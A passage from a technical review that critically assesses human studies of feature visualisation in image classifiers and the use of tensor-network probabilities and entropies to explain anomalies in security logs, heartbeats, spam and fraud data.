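Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first such test on hidden units, using the image classifier Inception V1 (GoogLeNet). In each trial, participants saw two photographs and had to choose the one that strongly activates a given unit. They were guided by reference images, usually nine that strongly activate the unit and nine that minimally activate it. These were either synthetic images made by the 2017 method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert or photographs from ImageNet, the network's training set.

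Ten people took part in the main experiment. They chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs, and did little better than chance (50%) with no reference images. The synthetic images therefore raised accuracy by roughly 30 percentage points, but the photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had intended only as a baseline, raised it by about 40. Correct answers were also 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic images. Scores were not significantly higher for units that looked especially interpretable. In a second experiment with 23 people, experts did no better than lay people.

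The task may favour photographs, because the images to be judged are photographs too. People could also choose correctly without knowing exactly what the unit responds to. In the earlier lawn-mower example, they wouldn't need to know whether it was the mower or the grass. Supporters of feature visualisation argue that a synthetic image isolates what the unit responds to.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested that argument. They made two copies of a strongly activating photograph and covered part of each with a square patch. They placed the patch where it reduced the unit's activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants chose the copy that they thought activated the unit more. Each of five groups of 50 crowd workers had a different kind of reference image, and two of the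 researchers also did every version of the task.

With synthetic images, the crowd workers chose correctly about 67% of the time. Photographs, blurred photographs and a mixture of photographs and synthetic images all gave 66% or 67%. People still scored 60% without reference images, so the synthetic images added only about 7 points. The simple rule of choosing the copy in which the main object is least hidden scored 63%. The two researchers scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd workers, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the low scores.

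| Task | No reference images | Synthetic images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the more activating photograph (Borowski and colleagues) | Close to 50% | 82% | 92% |
| The same, with a single reference image | Not applicable | 65% | 73% |
| Choose the copy whose patch does less damage (Zimmermann and colleagues) | 60% | About 67% | 66–67% |

A square patch is a crude intervention because it may cover only part of what the unit responds to. People did better when the two copies differed more in activation, so a more precise intervention might have produced higher scores. Still, this experiment gives no evidence that synthetic images are better than photographs at showing causes. The thesis *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a similar experiment with 174 participants, in which the choice of visualisation method significantly affected the chance of a correct answer. Its units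 came from the output layer, where each one represents a named class, so the result may not apply to hidden units.

The two early studies each used one network. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) therefore repeated the choice between two photographs for nine networks, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, though only 76,000 responses passed every quality check.

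No network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. Scores with photographs were around 80% for every network, and synthetic images were less helpful throughout. Zimmermann and colleagues then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks by using photographs from around the 99th percentile of activations instead of those with the most extreme activations. Scores with photographs dropped sharply, and scores with synthetic images fell close to chance, so people learned very little from the visualisations about how a unit behaves just short of its extremes.

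The comparison of synthetic images across networks is less reliable. Researchers had developed the visualisation method mainly on GoogLeNet, and Zimmermann and colleagues could adapt only its most important settings to each of the other networks. Some of the poor scores for newer networks may therefore be due to the method. However, the method can't explain why photographs were also no more helpful for newer networks.

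### Newer studies

A control experiment in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) exposed a flaw in the two-photograph task. The experiment replaced the strongly activating reference images with photographs from the middle of each unit's ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, two of the nine networks from 2023. They could still use the weakly activating reference images to rule out the wrong answer.

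The size of this bonus varies between networks, so it can change their ranking. In the 2023 results, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. But ResNet-50 was only 23 points above its own guessing baseline, while ViT-B/32 was 27 points above its own.

Some of the 82% accuracy that Borowski and colleagues reported probably also came from participants ruling out wrong answers. Their main finding is less open to this objection, because they also tested people with only one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones. Participants could not use elimination in that test, and they still scored higher with photographs (73%) than with feature visualisations (65%).

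Colin and colleagues designed a new test using latents from sparse autoencoders in six networks. For each latent, people saw a synthetic visualisation, nine photographs and heatmaps of where the latent was active in those photographs. They then clicked where they expected it to be active in a new photograph, so they could not find the answer by eliminating a wrong one. A click scored 50 if the latent's activation at that point was average, and 100 if that point was the most active. In other trials, people described the latent in writing. The analysis covers 13,400 responses from 377 people.

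A standard classifier scored 86, and four networks of similar size pretrained for general use scored between 71 and 80. Ranking the networks by the written descriptions gave a similar order. Interpretability did not correlate significantly with performance on any of three visual tasks, but with six networks, only a very strong correlation would have been significant. The results support the earlier conclusion that better networks aren't automatically easier to interpret. They don't show how much the synthetic images helped, because everyone also saw photographs and heatmaps.

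People's confidence was a poor guide to how interpretable the latents were. In the written task they were most confident about the latents of DINOv2, which had the lowest score for clicks and the least agreement between descriptions. This is a reason for caution about studies that ask people whether an explanation seems clear, such as *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), in which 16 students looked at visualisations of latents and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether each was interpretable. Prediction tests are more informative but slow. The 21 participants in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) took 25 minutes on average to work through two latents.

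Better visualisations might also change the results. VITAL (Görgün et al., 2025) adjusts an image until its activations in several layers have a similar distribution to those of real reference images, instead of maximising a unit's activation. For a class unit, the reference images are random photographs of the class. For a hidden unit, they are the image patches that activate it most, and the method gives less weight to activations that are irrelevant to the unit.

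Görgün and colleagues tested VITAL's images on 58 people, who rated how well an image matched a class name, rated how well it matched the patches that activate a hidden unit, and described an image in their own words. VITAL did better than older methods on all three tasks. CLIP, a separate image model, recognised the intended class in 66.6% of VITAL's images for ResNet-50, compared with 12.9% of images from MACO, an older method, and 69.1% of real photographs.

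These are large improvements in legibility, but none of the three tasks asked people to predict an activation. Because VITAL copies the statistics of real photographs of a class, its image might look like the class even if the network relies on only one part of the photographs, such as the background. The main human study also didn't test whether VITAL's images are more useful than the photographs themselves, although older visualisations had proved less useful than photographs.

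### When a visualisation is unreliable

Human experiments can't separate a bad picture from a poor reader. Geirhos and colleagues therefore define reliability without reference to people. A visualisation method is unreliable, they write, if someone can change a unit's visualisation without changing the unit's behaviour on relevant test data. Their formula describes a different failure. It calls a method m unreliable if there are two units u and v such that

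m(u) = m(v), but u and v behave differently

The verbal definition describes a visualisation that changes while the behaviour stays the same, whereas the formula describes two units that behave differently but have the same visualisation, so nobody could tell them apart by looking at it.

Someone can make a network's visualisations misleading while hardly changing its behaviour. Geirhos and colleagues also ask whether visualisations can be trusted in networks that nobody has tampered with.

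The experiment used the output units of Inception V1, because it is clear what each one should detect. The premise was that if a visualisation of "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same hidden units as photographs of cats. Similarity was measured in each layer as the rank correlation between two sets of activations, rescaled so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

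In the first two thirds of the layers, the visualisations scored close to 0. The activations for a visualisation of a cat were about as similar to those for a photograph of a cat as to those for an aeroplane or a pizza. Similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualisation may differ from photographs in simple properties such as colour and texture, but other researchers describe many of the low-scoring layers as detecting parts of objects, and in those layers a good picture of a cat should resemble a real one.

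This is good evidence against treating the visualisation as a typical input, but weaker evidence against using it to identify a unit's preferred pattern. A black line on a white background probably produces very different activations from a photograph too, but it can still be a good test of whether a unit responds to lines. The experiment also covers only one network and one visualisation method. VITAL would probably do better on this check, partly because it optimises something similar to what the check measures, but Geirhos and colleagues stress that passing would not prove a method trustworthy.

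### What the maximum says about the rest

Geirhos and colleagues prove a theorem about what anyone could learn from a perfect visualisation. They treat a unit as a function f whose inputs and output all lie between 0 and 1. They assume that the visualisation gives the input with the highest activation, the input with the lowest, and both activation values. The task is to predict f(x) for a new input x.

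Always guessing the midpoint, (f_max + f_min)/2, gives an error of at most half the range. According to the theorem, no other rule can guarantee a smaller error if all we know is that f is a neural network, even one trained in the usual way. For any rule and any such f, there is another network with the same visualisation for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some input. A second theorem shows that we can't even reliably tell whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

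Much simpler functions have the same problem. Take two functions of a single input:

f(x) = x¹⁰
g(x) = 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰

The functions f and g both increase from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, so they have the same visualisation. At x = 0.5, however, f is 0.001 and g is 0.999.

Even for a weighted sum of two inputs, knowing where the function is lowest and highest isn't enough to predict its other values. The functions 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ are both lowest at (0, 0) and highest at (1, 1), with values of 0 and 1. For the input (1, 0), one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1. Of the types of function that Geirhos and colleagues consider, only constants and straight-line functions of one input can be predicted exactly from the visualisation. If a function is guaranteed to change slowly enough, the visualisation can at least show whether its output for a new input is closer to the minimum or the maximum.

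The result for weighted sums depends on how the search limits the input. If the search fixes the input's length, as Erhan and colleagues did, the preferred input of a linear unit is proportional to its weights. That input, together with the highest and lowest activations, determines the unit completely. This doesn't apply to deeper units, because they aren't linear.

The theorem rules out a guarantee that visualisations are reliable, but it doesn't show that they are useless. The network that defeats a given prediction rule may be very different from the networks people train, and participants in the experiments predicted activations better than chance. But nobody can tell from a visualisation alone whether it belongs to a unit whose activations are easy to predict.

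### Visualisations as hypotheses

Defenders of feature visualisation can accept most of this, because they don't rely on the picture alone. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) list seven kinds of evidence for what a unit detects. Visualisation is one, and others include photographs that activate the unit, artificial images drawn to test a hypothesis, and the weights that connect the unit to its neighbours. Geirhos and colleagues similarly recommend visualisations for exploration but not for confirmation, and always together with other methods.

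*Zoom In* argues that a visualisation establishes a causal link, since everything in the image was added to make the unit more active. This claim is too strong for most methods, because smoothing and other constraints also shape the image. Even where the claim holds, the occlusion experiment suggests that people struggle to work out from the visualisation which part of a photograph matters to the unit's activation.

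The best example of a successful check concerns a group of units in Inception V1. Their visualisations show curves, with a different orientation for each unit, which suggested that the units detect curves. *Curve Detectors*, a follow-up article, reports tests of this on unit 3b:379 and its neighbours.

1. They drew artificial curves and varied the orientation and radius. Those that resembled a unit's visualisation raised its activation by up to 24 standard deviations above its average on real images.
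2. They drew angles instead of curves. The units responded more weakly, and the response grew as the researchers rounded the corners.
3. They rotated photographs that activated one unit. Its activation gradually fell while that of the unit for the next orientation rose.
4. One researcher, Nick Cammarata, sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. The images labelled as curves were mostly those with high activations.

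These tests could have failed. For instance, if the units had responded to any line at the right angle, sharp corners would have activated them as strongly as smooth curves.

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, then used what they had learned to build a curve detector. They set the weights of a small network by hand and compared it with the original on artificial curves. The two responded similarly across a range of radii and orientations. This is much stronger evidence than a guess based on a picture, since a wrong account of how the units work would probably have produced a detector that behaved differently.

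Some uncertainty remains about the unit's weaker responses. It is active in about 11% of cases, usually only slightly, and clear or imperfect curves account for 55% of its average activation. The researchers attributed the rest to noisy images and to faint curves that Cammarata had missed. The set of units was also incomplete. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the same network and found latents for curves in orientations that the known units did not cover.

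Curves are also an unusually easy case, because anyone can draw thousands of them with exact properties and the units are only a few layers from the input. Testing a unit that detects dog heads in the same way would take far more work, although *Zoom In* suggests using a three-dimensional model.

### The same test for tensor networks

Geirhos and colleagues do not discuss tensor networks, so applying their definition to these models is an inference, not a published result. The behaviour of a Born machine is the set of probabilities it assigns to all possible records. A marginal probability is a sum of some of these, so it can't change unless the behaviour does. It therefore meets the verbal definition, as do conditional probabilities and classical mutual information.

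Entanglement entropy fails because reversing the sign of an amplitude can change the entropy without changing any probability, as in the earlier example of two fair coins.

The formula is harder to satisfy. Two independent fair coins have the same single-feature probabilities as the earlier pair of features that match 99% of the time, so someone who saw only those probabilities could not tell the two models apart.

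| Explanation | Can it change while the behaviour stays the same? | Can it stay the same while the behaviour changes? |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of all records | No | No |
| Single-feature probabilities | No | Yes |
| Entanglement entropy | Yes | Yes |
| Feature visualisation | Yes | Yes |

Any short summary of a large model leaves something out, so a "yes" in the last column is often acceptable. A "yes" in the middle column is more serious because it means the explanation can vary for reasons unrelated to the model's behaviour.

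The marginals pass only if "behaviour" means the whole distribution. Geirhos and colleagues define behaviour on relevant test data, and a test set covers very little of a large distribution. In the model of handwritten digits that Han and colleagues trained, a typical test image had a probability of around 10⁻¹³. Two models could agree on thousands of test images and still have different marginals, because almost all of the probability lies elsewhere. To compare the marginals, an analyst can calculate them exactly for both models.

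### Human tests of tensor networks

Passing this test doesn't mean that people understand the explanation. User experiments have tested feature visualisations, but a December 2026 search of one large preprint archive found no user studies of tensor-network explanations. The search did not cover other databases, so a study may exist elsewhere.

The survey *Tensor Networks Meet Neural Networks* (2023) calls interpretability "largely underexplored" in work that combines the two kinds of model. Its examples concern what researchers can extract from a tensor network, such as mutual information or interactions between features. Other papers compare predictive performance. For instance, *A Tensor Network Framework for Interpretable Graph Analysis of Brain Networks* compares its MPS with XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees.

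As far as that search shows, the claim that an MPS is easier to understand than a neural network is therefore untested on people. A test could follow the design of the image experiments. Analysts would predict which change to an unusual log entry would lower its NLL most. One group would see probabilities from the MPS, another would see no explanation, and a third would see simple counts from the training data, which would play the same role as the photographs in the image experiments. If analysts did just as well with the counts, the MPS's probabilities would have helped them no more than the data it learned from, though the MPS might still be the better detector.

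## Case studies of anomalies explained by trained tensor networks

Without user studies, the evidence for tensor-network explanations comes mostly from demonstrations. Researchers train a model on mostly normal records, use it to flag unusual ones, and then use its probabilities and entropies to explain why those records stand out. Anomaly detection suits a Born machine because a record's negative log-likelihood can serve directly as its anomaly score.

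### Attacks in computer logs

The cybersecurity experiment by Aizpurua and colleagues used data from CounterCraft, a company that uses deception to study attackers. The data consist of five sets of system events, each covering one day. Of the 674,704 events, 1,007 belong to reported incidents. The first set has 140,202 events, 34 of them incident-related. The fifth has 194,766 events and contains 822 of the incident-related ones, more than 80% of the total.

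The researchers described each event by 23 features and trained an MPS with a bond dimension of around 120 on the first 70% of the benign events. They kept the events in chronological order because shuffling them harmed training. The model flags an event as an anomaly if its NLL exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attack events but raises more false alarms.

The researchers report that, after they tuned the threshold, the model flagged an average of 83.5% of incident events and detected every type of attack. It also flagged 1.39% of benign events, which is lower than the rate for many traditional methods and similar to the rate for an autoencoder. If they tuned the threshold on the same attacks they used to measure performance, the model would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

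Multiverse Computing's press release *Researchers develop quantum-inspired algorithm that improves cyber attack detection* (2024) reports a detection rate of 100% of attacks and says that one attack usually consists of 20 to 80 events, so the 1,007 events would make up roughly 13 to 50 attacks. If one flagged event is enough to count an attack as detected, the 100% rate is less informative about the model than the 83.5% figure, because a detector that flagged 1.39% of all events at random would catch about 24% of attacks with 20 events and 67% of attacks with 80.

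Aizpurua and colleagues also report a precision of 92.3%. Precision is the share of flagged events that really belong to attacks, and this figure doesn't fit the others:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Incident events flagged | 0.835 × 1,007 | 841 |
| Benign events outside the training set | 0.3 × 673,697 | 202,109 |
| Benign events flagged | 0.0139 × 202,109 | 2,809 |
| Precision | 841 / (841 + 2,809) | 23% |

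To reach a precision of 92.3% with 841 correct alerts, the model could raise only about 70 false ones, one-fortieth of the number in the table. Even on the fifth day, which had by far the most incident events, the same rates give a precision of 46%, so looking at the days separately doesn't resolve the conflict. A test set with five benign events for every incident event would give 92.3%, but the logs contain more than 600.

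A precision of 23% could still be useful when only one event in 670 belongs to an attack. But at a false positive rate of 1.39%, an average full day of logs would produce almost 1,900 false alarms, so analysts would need a quick way to see why the model flagged each event.

### Reasons for an alert

Aizpurua and colleagues explain alerts by identifying individual features whose values have low probability. Their example uses averages over many events and lists ten of the 23 features. The last column below, calculated from the other two, shows how much more each feature adds to the negative log-likelihood (NLL) for attacks than for benign events.

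| Feature | Mean probability, benign | Mean probability, attack | Difference in NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.47 | −0.14 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.03 | 3.37 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 3.31 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.48 | −0.16 |
| 19 | 0.50 | 0.61 | −0.20 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.24 | −0.41 |
| 21 | 0.31 | 0.41 | −0.28 |
| 22 | 0.31 | 0.47 | −0.42 |
| Product of all 23 | 2.14 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6.06 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 17.4 |

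Features 2, 3 and 4 account for slightly more than half of the total difference, so an analyst would know to look first at things like the path of the parent process. Six of the ten features contribute in the opposite direction because their values are more typical in attacks than in benign events. The total is only a rough guide because, as shown earlier, multiplying single-feature probabilities gives the wrong answer when features depend on each other.

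The paper's "mean NLL" values are also actually minus the base-10 logarithm of the mean likelihood, whereas the training formula takes the natural logarithm of each event's probability before averaging. The change of base only rescales the numbers, but averaging before taking the logarithm hides the improbable events that a detector is meant to find. For example, two events with probabilities of 10⁻² and 10⁻¹⁰ have an average NLL of 6 in base 10, but minus the logarithm of their average probability is only 2.3 because the more probable event dominates the average.

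Aizpurua and colleagues also compare the model's probabilities for one feature with how often each value occurs in the data. The two distributions are similar but not identical, and they attribute the gap to correlations between features. Correlations alone can't produce one. In the earlier example of two features that match 99% of the time, each feature is still 0 in half of all records, so a model that has learned the pair perfectly gives a marginal probability of exactly 0.5. The gap must come from an imperfect fit or from differences between the events used for training and those used for the comparison.

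This changes how to interpret the gap's growth with von Neumann entropy across most features. The researchers say they expected this growth because an entangled feature is less independent. A more likely reason is that the model fits strongly dependent features less well, for example because its bond dimension is too small. If so, its probabilities are least accurate for the features that look most connected.

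It also means the table of mean probabilities doesn't require a tensor network. Counting how often each value occurs in the benign training events would give the same kind of explanation, without any error from fitting a model.

### Conditional probabilities and mutual information

Conditional probabilities add context that single-feature probabilities lack. Feature 1 has eleven possible values, and the researchers calculated their probabilities with and without feature 21 fixed at 0:

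| Value of feature 1 | Feature 21 unknown | Feature 21 = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.036 |
| 5 | 0.0003 | 0.003 |
| 6 | 0.099 | 0.009 |

The other six values are rare in both columns. Value 6 is fairly common overall but eleven times less likely when feature 21 is 0, so an event with this combination deserves attention. The joint distribution shows this, while a list of single-feature probabilities might not.

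The table also limits how often feature 21 can be 0. Events with feature 1 at 5 and feature 21 at 0 can't be more common than all events with feature 1 at 5, so feature 21 is 0 in at most about 10% of the model's distribution (0.0003/0.003). The second column therefore describes a minority of events.

The first column is hard to reconcile with the table of mean probabilities. If the model matches the benign events, the average probability it assigns to their feature 1 values should be about 0.54² + 0.33² + 0.099² = 0.41. The table of means lists 0.18 for feature 1 and 0.41 for feature 0. The two tables may number the features differently, or the benign events used for the averages may differ from those used in training. If the numbering differs, a reader can't safely combine findings about a feature from different parts of the paper, such as its entropy and its mean probability.

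The researchers also produced a heatmap of the mutual information between all pairs of features, in which some pairs are closely related and others almost independent. They suggest placing related columns next to each other in the chain, to make better use of the model's bond dimension, and merging columns that carry the same information or no longer monitoring them separately. These uses are sensible and need only a rough ranking of pairs.

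They present the polynomial scaling of such an analysis as an advantage over exponential alternatives. But there are only 253 pairs, and counting values in the log is enough to estimate the mutual information of each pair or a conditional probability with one feature fixed. The MPS becomes more useful when an analyst fixes ten or twenty features at once, because the log may then contain few or no matching events.

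### Preprocessing, comparisons and commercial interests

The paper lists principal component analysis (PCA) among its preprocessing steps. PCA replaces the original columns with uncorrelated weighted sums of them. No single original column is responsible for an improbable value in one of these sums, so an analyst has to work back through the weights. At least some of the 23 features don't look like raw components, since feature 2 has a recognisable meaning and feature 1 takes only eleven values, so PCA may have served only to select or group columns. Its role matters because an exact probability is of little use to someone who doesn't know what the feature represents.

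Aizpurua and colleagues name several post-hoc methods, including Shapley values, sensitivity analysis and activation maximisation, but did not run any of them. Their experiment therefore can't show that the MPS gives better explanations than these methods would give for an autoencoder. They also write that autoencoders don't inherently reveal why they flagged a record, but an autoencoder's anomaly score is usually the sum of squared differences between each feature and its reconstruction, so an analyst can read off each feature's share. Those shares can mislead, much as single-feature probabilities can, but they would have been an obvious baseline.

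The researchers have a commercial interest in the result because they are affiliated with Multiverse Computing, which sells tensor-network software, including a product that compresses language models. Samuel Palmer lists no other affiliation. Borja Aizpurua also lists Tecnun, part of the University of Navarra, and Román Orús, the company's chief scientific officer, also lists the Donostia International Physics Center and the Basque science foundation Ikerbasque. The data are available only on request, but the researchers plan to repeat the work on three well-known intrusion datasets (KDD Cup 1999, CIC-IDS2017 and UNSW-NB15), which would make it much easier for others to check.

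### Heartbeats, satellite images and spam

Hohenfeld and colleagues extended the approach to real-valued data and tested both an MPS and a tree tensor network on public datasets. They rescale each feature to lie between 0 and 1 and encode it with the functions

gₙ(x) = √(2n + 1) P̃ₙ(x)

where P̃ₙ is a shifted Legendre polynomial. The first three functions are 1, √3(2x − 1) and √5(6x² − 6x + 1). They are orthonormal, so summing out a feature requires no numerical integration.

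The models use four to six functions per feature. More functions allow sharper distributions but make the tensors larger. With four functions, a feature's learned density is a polynomial of degree at most six, and with six functions, the limit is ten. These polynomials can fit a broad hump well but not a narrow spike, such as the one at zero for a word that most emails don't contain.

The three datasets are small:

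- ECG5000 contains 4,998 heartbeats from one patient with congestive heart failure, each described by 140 measurements.
- Satellite contains 6,435 image patches of 3 × 3 pixels, recorded in four bands, which gives 36 features.
- Spambase contains 4,601 emails with 57 features, mainly counts of particular words and characters.

The researchers mixed 95% normal records with 5% anomalies and trained the models without labels. Half of the anomalies came from the datasets and half were artificial, so the scores partly measure how well the models detect artificial anomalies. The researchers compared the models with three other detectors. A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around normal records, an isolation forest flags records that a few random splits can separate from the rest, and an autoencoder flags records that it reconstructs badly.

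The table shows the average area under the curve (AUC) on records held out from training. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal record, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | ECG5000 | Satellite | Spambase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPS | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Tree tensor network | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| One-class SVM | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
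| Isolation forest | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Autoencoder | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

The tree was best for heartbeats and the isolation forest was best for the other two datasets. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between test sets, which had a standard deviation of about 0.05 for Satellite and Spambase. The tensor networks are competitive, but they have 1.5 to 2.5 times as many parameters as the autoencoder. Training is also slow because it updates two neighbouring tensors at a time, and the very small probabilities require double-precision arithmetic, so the researchers chose small datasets.

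The researchers explain one anomalous heartbeat by plotting it against the model's mean and standard deviation at each of the 140 points. The heartbeat leaves the expected range in several places, most visibly near the end, where the signal rises sharply and then reverses. They recognise this as a sign of premature ventricular contraction, a type of irregular heartbeat. Both tensor networks identify the unusual section, but it stands out more with the tree because its ranges are narrower.

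This explanation matches medical knowledge, but it again depends only on single features. The mean and standard deviation of normal heartbeats at each point would give a similar plot without a tensor network. The width of the range also matters because, if the values were normally distributed, an ordinary heartbeat would lie more than one standard deviation from the mean at about 44 of the 140 points. The researchers leave the choice of range to experts in the field.

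The spam example makes better use of the joint distribution. The researchers flagged several unusual features in one email, fixed the features that looked normal, and calculated what values the model would expect for the flagged ones. An analyst can then see how those features would have to change to fit the rest of the email. A frequency table could not easily provide this kind of explanation, because it would contain few emails, if any, with the same values for all the unflagged features. For feature 57, even the expected value lay outside the normal range across all emails, so the single-feature test would flag the feature even if it had exactly that value. Hohenfeld and colleagues conclude that neither technique should be used alone.

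For the satellite images, the researchers calculated the mutual information between all pairs of features from both tensor networks, then estimated it directly from the data with histograms for comparison. The values from the networks formed a regular pattern that reflects how the pixels and bands are arranged. The histogram estimates showed a fainter version of this pattern for the normal records, but not for the contaminated data on which the networks had trained. This suggests that the networks had learned the structure of normal images despite the anomalies in their training data.

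However, the researchers compared the matrices by eye after rescaling each one to run from 0 to 1, so the comparison shows whether the patterns match but not whether the amounts of information do. A few extreme values can also distort a histogram estimate, so a method less sensitive to outliers might have found the pattern in the contaminated data as well.

### Explanations without an answer key

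These demonstrations show that the promised quantities can be computed from models of real data, and that some of the results make sense to someone who knows the subject. They can't show how often the explanations are right. CounterCraft's incident reports identify which events belonged to attacks, but the experiment didn't use a list of the features that made each event suspicious. The heartbeat plot looks convincing, but it is one example out of thousands, and it is easy to find a plausible explanation after the fact.

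Researchers could easily test the explanations by changing a few chosen features in normal records and counting how often the explanation ranks those features first. Some changes should leave every single value ordinary but create an unusual combination, since this is where an MPS ought to beat simple counts. Scharf and colleagues' radar experiment came close to this by deliberately altering a pixel, but it tested a classifier's entropies, not its explanations of individual anomalies. The artificial anomalies in Hohenfeld and colleagues' study could have served the same purpose if the researchers had altered only known features and then scored the explanations.

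### Later work

Sornsaeng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *SMT-AD*, developed a much smaller tensor-network detector and used entropy to choose its features. The model turns each record into its own quantum-like state and trains on normal records so that their states are close to a fixed reference state. It classifies a record as an anomaly if its state is far from the reference. Because each record has its own state, a feature's entropy varies from record to record, whereas Aizpurua and colleagues calculate one entropy per feature for the whole model.

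In credit card data, the average entropy of a feature was up to six times as high for fraudulent transactions as for normal ones. Part of this difference follows from the design, because the reference state has no entanglement and training therefore pushes normal records towards low entropy, while anomalies can have higher entropy. The design doesn't determine which features differ most, though, so ranking features by this difference could still be informative.

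Sornsaeng and colleagues tested this by retraining the model on only the 18 of 30 features that had high entropy in fraudulent transactions. The AUC stayed at 94.8%, while the area under the precision-recall curve, which is more sensitive to false alarms when anomalies are rare, rose from 36.9% to 62.2%. The number of parameters fell from 620 to 380. This is stronger evidence than a plausible plot, because poorly chosen features would probably have made the detector worse.

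However, the researchers selected the features using fraudulent transactions, all of which they had assigned to the test set, so the improvement may partly come from choosing features that suit the test data. The smaller model still scored below an earlier tensor-network detector (72.7%) and slightly below a one-class SVM (64.0%). Comparing it with a model that uses 18 features chosen by a simpler statistic, such as the difference in average values, would show whether entropy was needed.

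The credit card data also show how PCA can limit an explanation. Of the 30 features, 28 are principal components, and the other two are the time and amount of each transaction. A high entropy therefore usually points to a component rather than something like the place of a purchase, so a fraud expert can't judge whether the explanation makes sense.

In *X-MalNet*, Anthony, Wilson and Adams (2025) propose detecting malware with an MPS that learns the joint distribution of a file's features and its label. They derive short rules by fixing some features and summing over the others. Because the model includes the label, the rules explain malware rather than unusual files in general. They call the preliminary results impressive in their poster abstract but give no figures.

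Explanations based on entanglement entropy may depend on when training stops. *A Tensor Network Framework for Interpretable Graph Analysis of Brain Networks* reports that entanglement entropy and other quantities in its MPS classifier reorganise abruptly and simultaneously during training. The paper compares this to grokking, where a neural network suddenly starts to do well on new data long after it has fitted its training data. If anomaly detectors behave similarly, two analysts who stop training at different points could get different entropies from the same log. A study that explains anomalies with entropy should therefore report how stable the entropy is during training.

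## Feature-removal tests and comparisons with Shapley values

Sornsaeng and colleagues tested their entropy ranking by retraining the fraud detector on 18 of its 30 features. Other researchers have run similar tests on tensor networks that classify images, particle collisions and passenger records. They rank the features by entanglement entropy, remove the lowest-ranked ones, and measure the remaining accuracy.

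A thorough version has six steps:

1. Train the model and rank its features, using only the training data.
2. Remove the features with the lowest entropy.
3. Measure accuracy on the test data, either with the same model or with a new one trained on the remaining features.
4. Remove the same number of features at random, many times over, and measure accuracy each time.
5. Do the same with other rankings, such as permutation importance or the mutual information between each feature and the label.
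6. Repeat everything for different numbers of features and different splits of the data.

This test shows which features the model needs for accuracy, which is one of the five importance questions. It therefore checks whether a feature's ties to the rest of the model help predict how much accuracy depends on that feature.

### Testing the same model or training a new one

The choice in the third step can change the result completely. Besides altering a single pixel, Scharf and colleagues planted a cue in the whole background of their radar images. They multiplied the background by a barely visible noise pattern, with a different pattern for each type of vehicle. Their accuracy figures allow two comparisons:

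| Planted cue | Trained and tested with the cue | Same network, clean images | New network, trained and tested on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One background pixel | 99.3% | 92.68% | 99.05% |
| Whole background | 99.86% | 82.18% | 99.05% |

The network that had learned to use the planted background lost almost 18 percentage points of accuracy when the background was removed. A network trained without it did nearly as well on clean images as the first network had done with it, because the vehicles themselves contain enough information. Someone auditing a model already in use should therefore test it without retraining, while someone deciding which sensors to buy should retrain the model.

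The entropies were high wherever the researchers had planted a cue, which agrees with the test that keeps the same network. However, Scharf and colleagues did not remove features in order of entropy or try any other ranking. The single pixel was also easy to find because its brightness levels for the eight vehicle types were 0.1 apart, with noise of at most about 1%. Calculating the mutual information between each pixel and the label would have revealed it immediately.

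Their description of entropy as a data-independent and exact measure of importance applies better to the weight tensor than to accuracy, which depends on which images occur. If a pixel had the same brightness in every new image, it could not help distinguish those images, but its entropy would stay the same.

### What zero entropy guarantees

In one case, entropy justifies removing a feature without any test. If feature i has an entropy of exactly zero, the classifier's weight tensor splits into two factors, and the score of class ℓ is

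f^ℓ(x) = g(xᵢ) × h^ℓ(all other features)

Changing xᵢ multiplies every class's score by the same number, so the predicted class stays the same unless that number is zero. Liu, Li and colleagues (2021) start from this fact in *Entanglement-Based Feature Extraction by Tensor Network Machine Learning* and discard features whose entropy is close to zero.

The reverse doesn't hold. In the earlier XOR example, x₃ and its copy x₄ had the highest possible entropy, although neither helped to predict the target. This contradicts the claim in *Quantum-inspired Machine Learning on high-energy physics data* (Felser, Trenti and colleagues, 2020) that the entropy is zero if the features on one side of a cut provide no valuable information for the classification.

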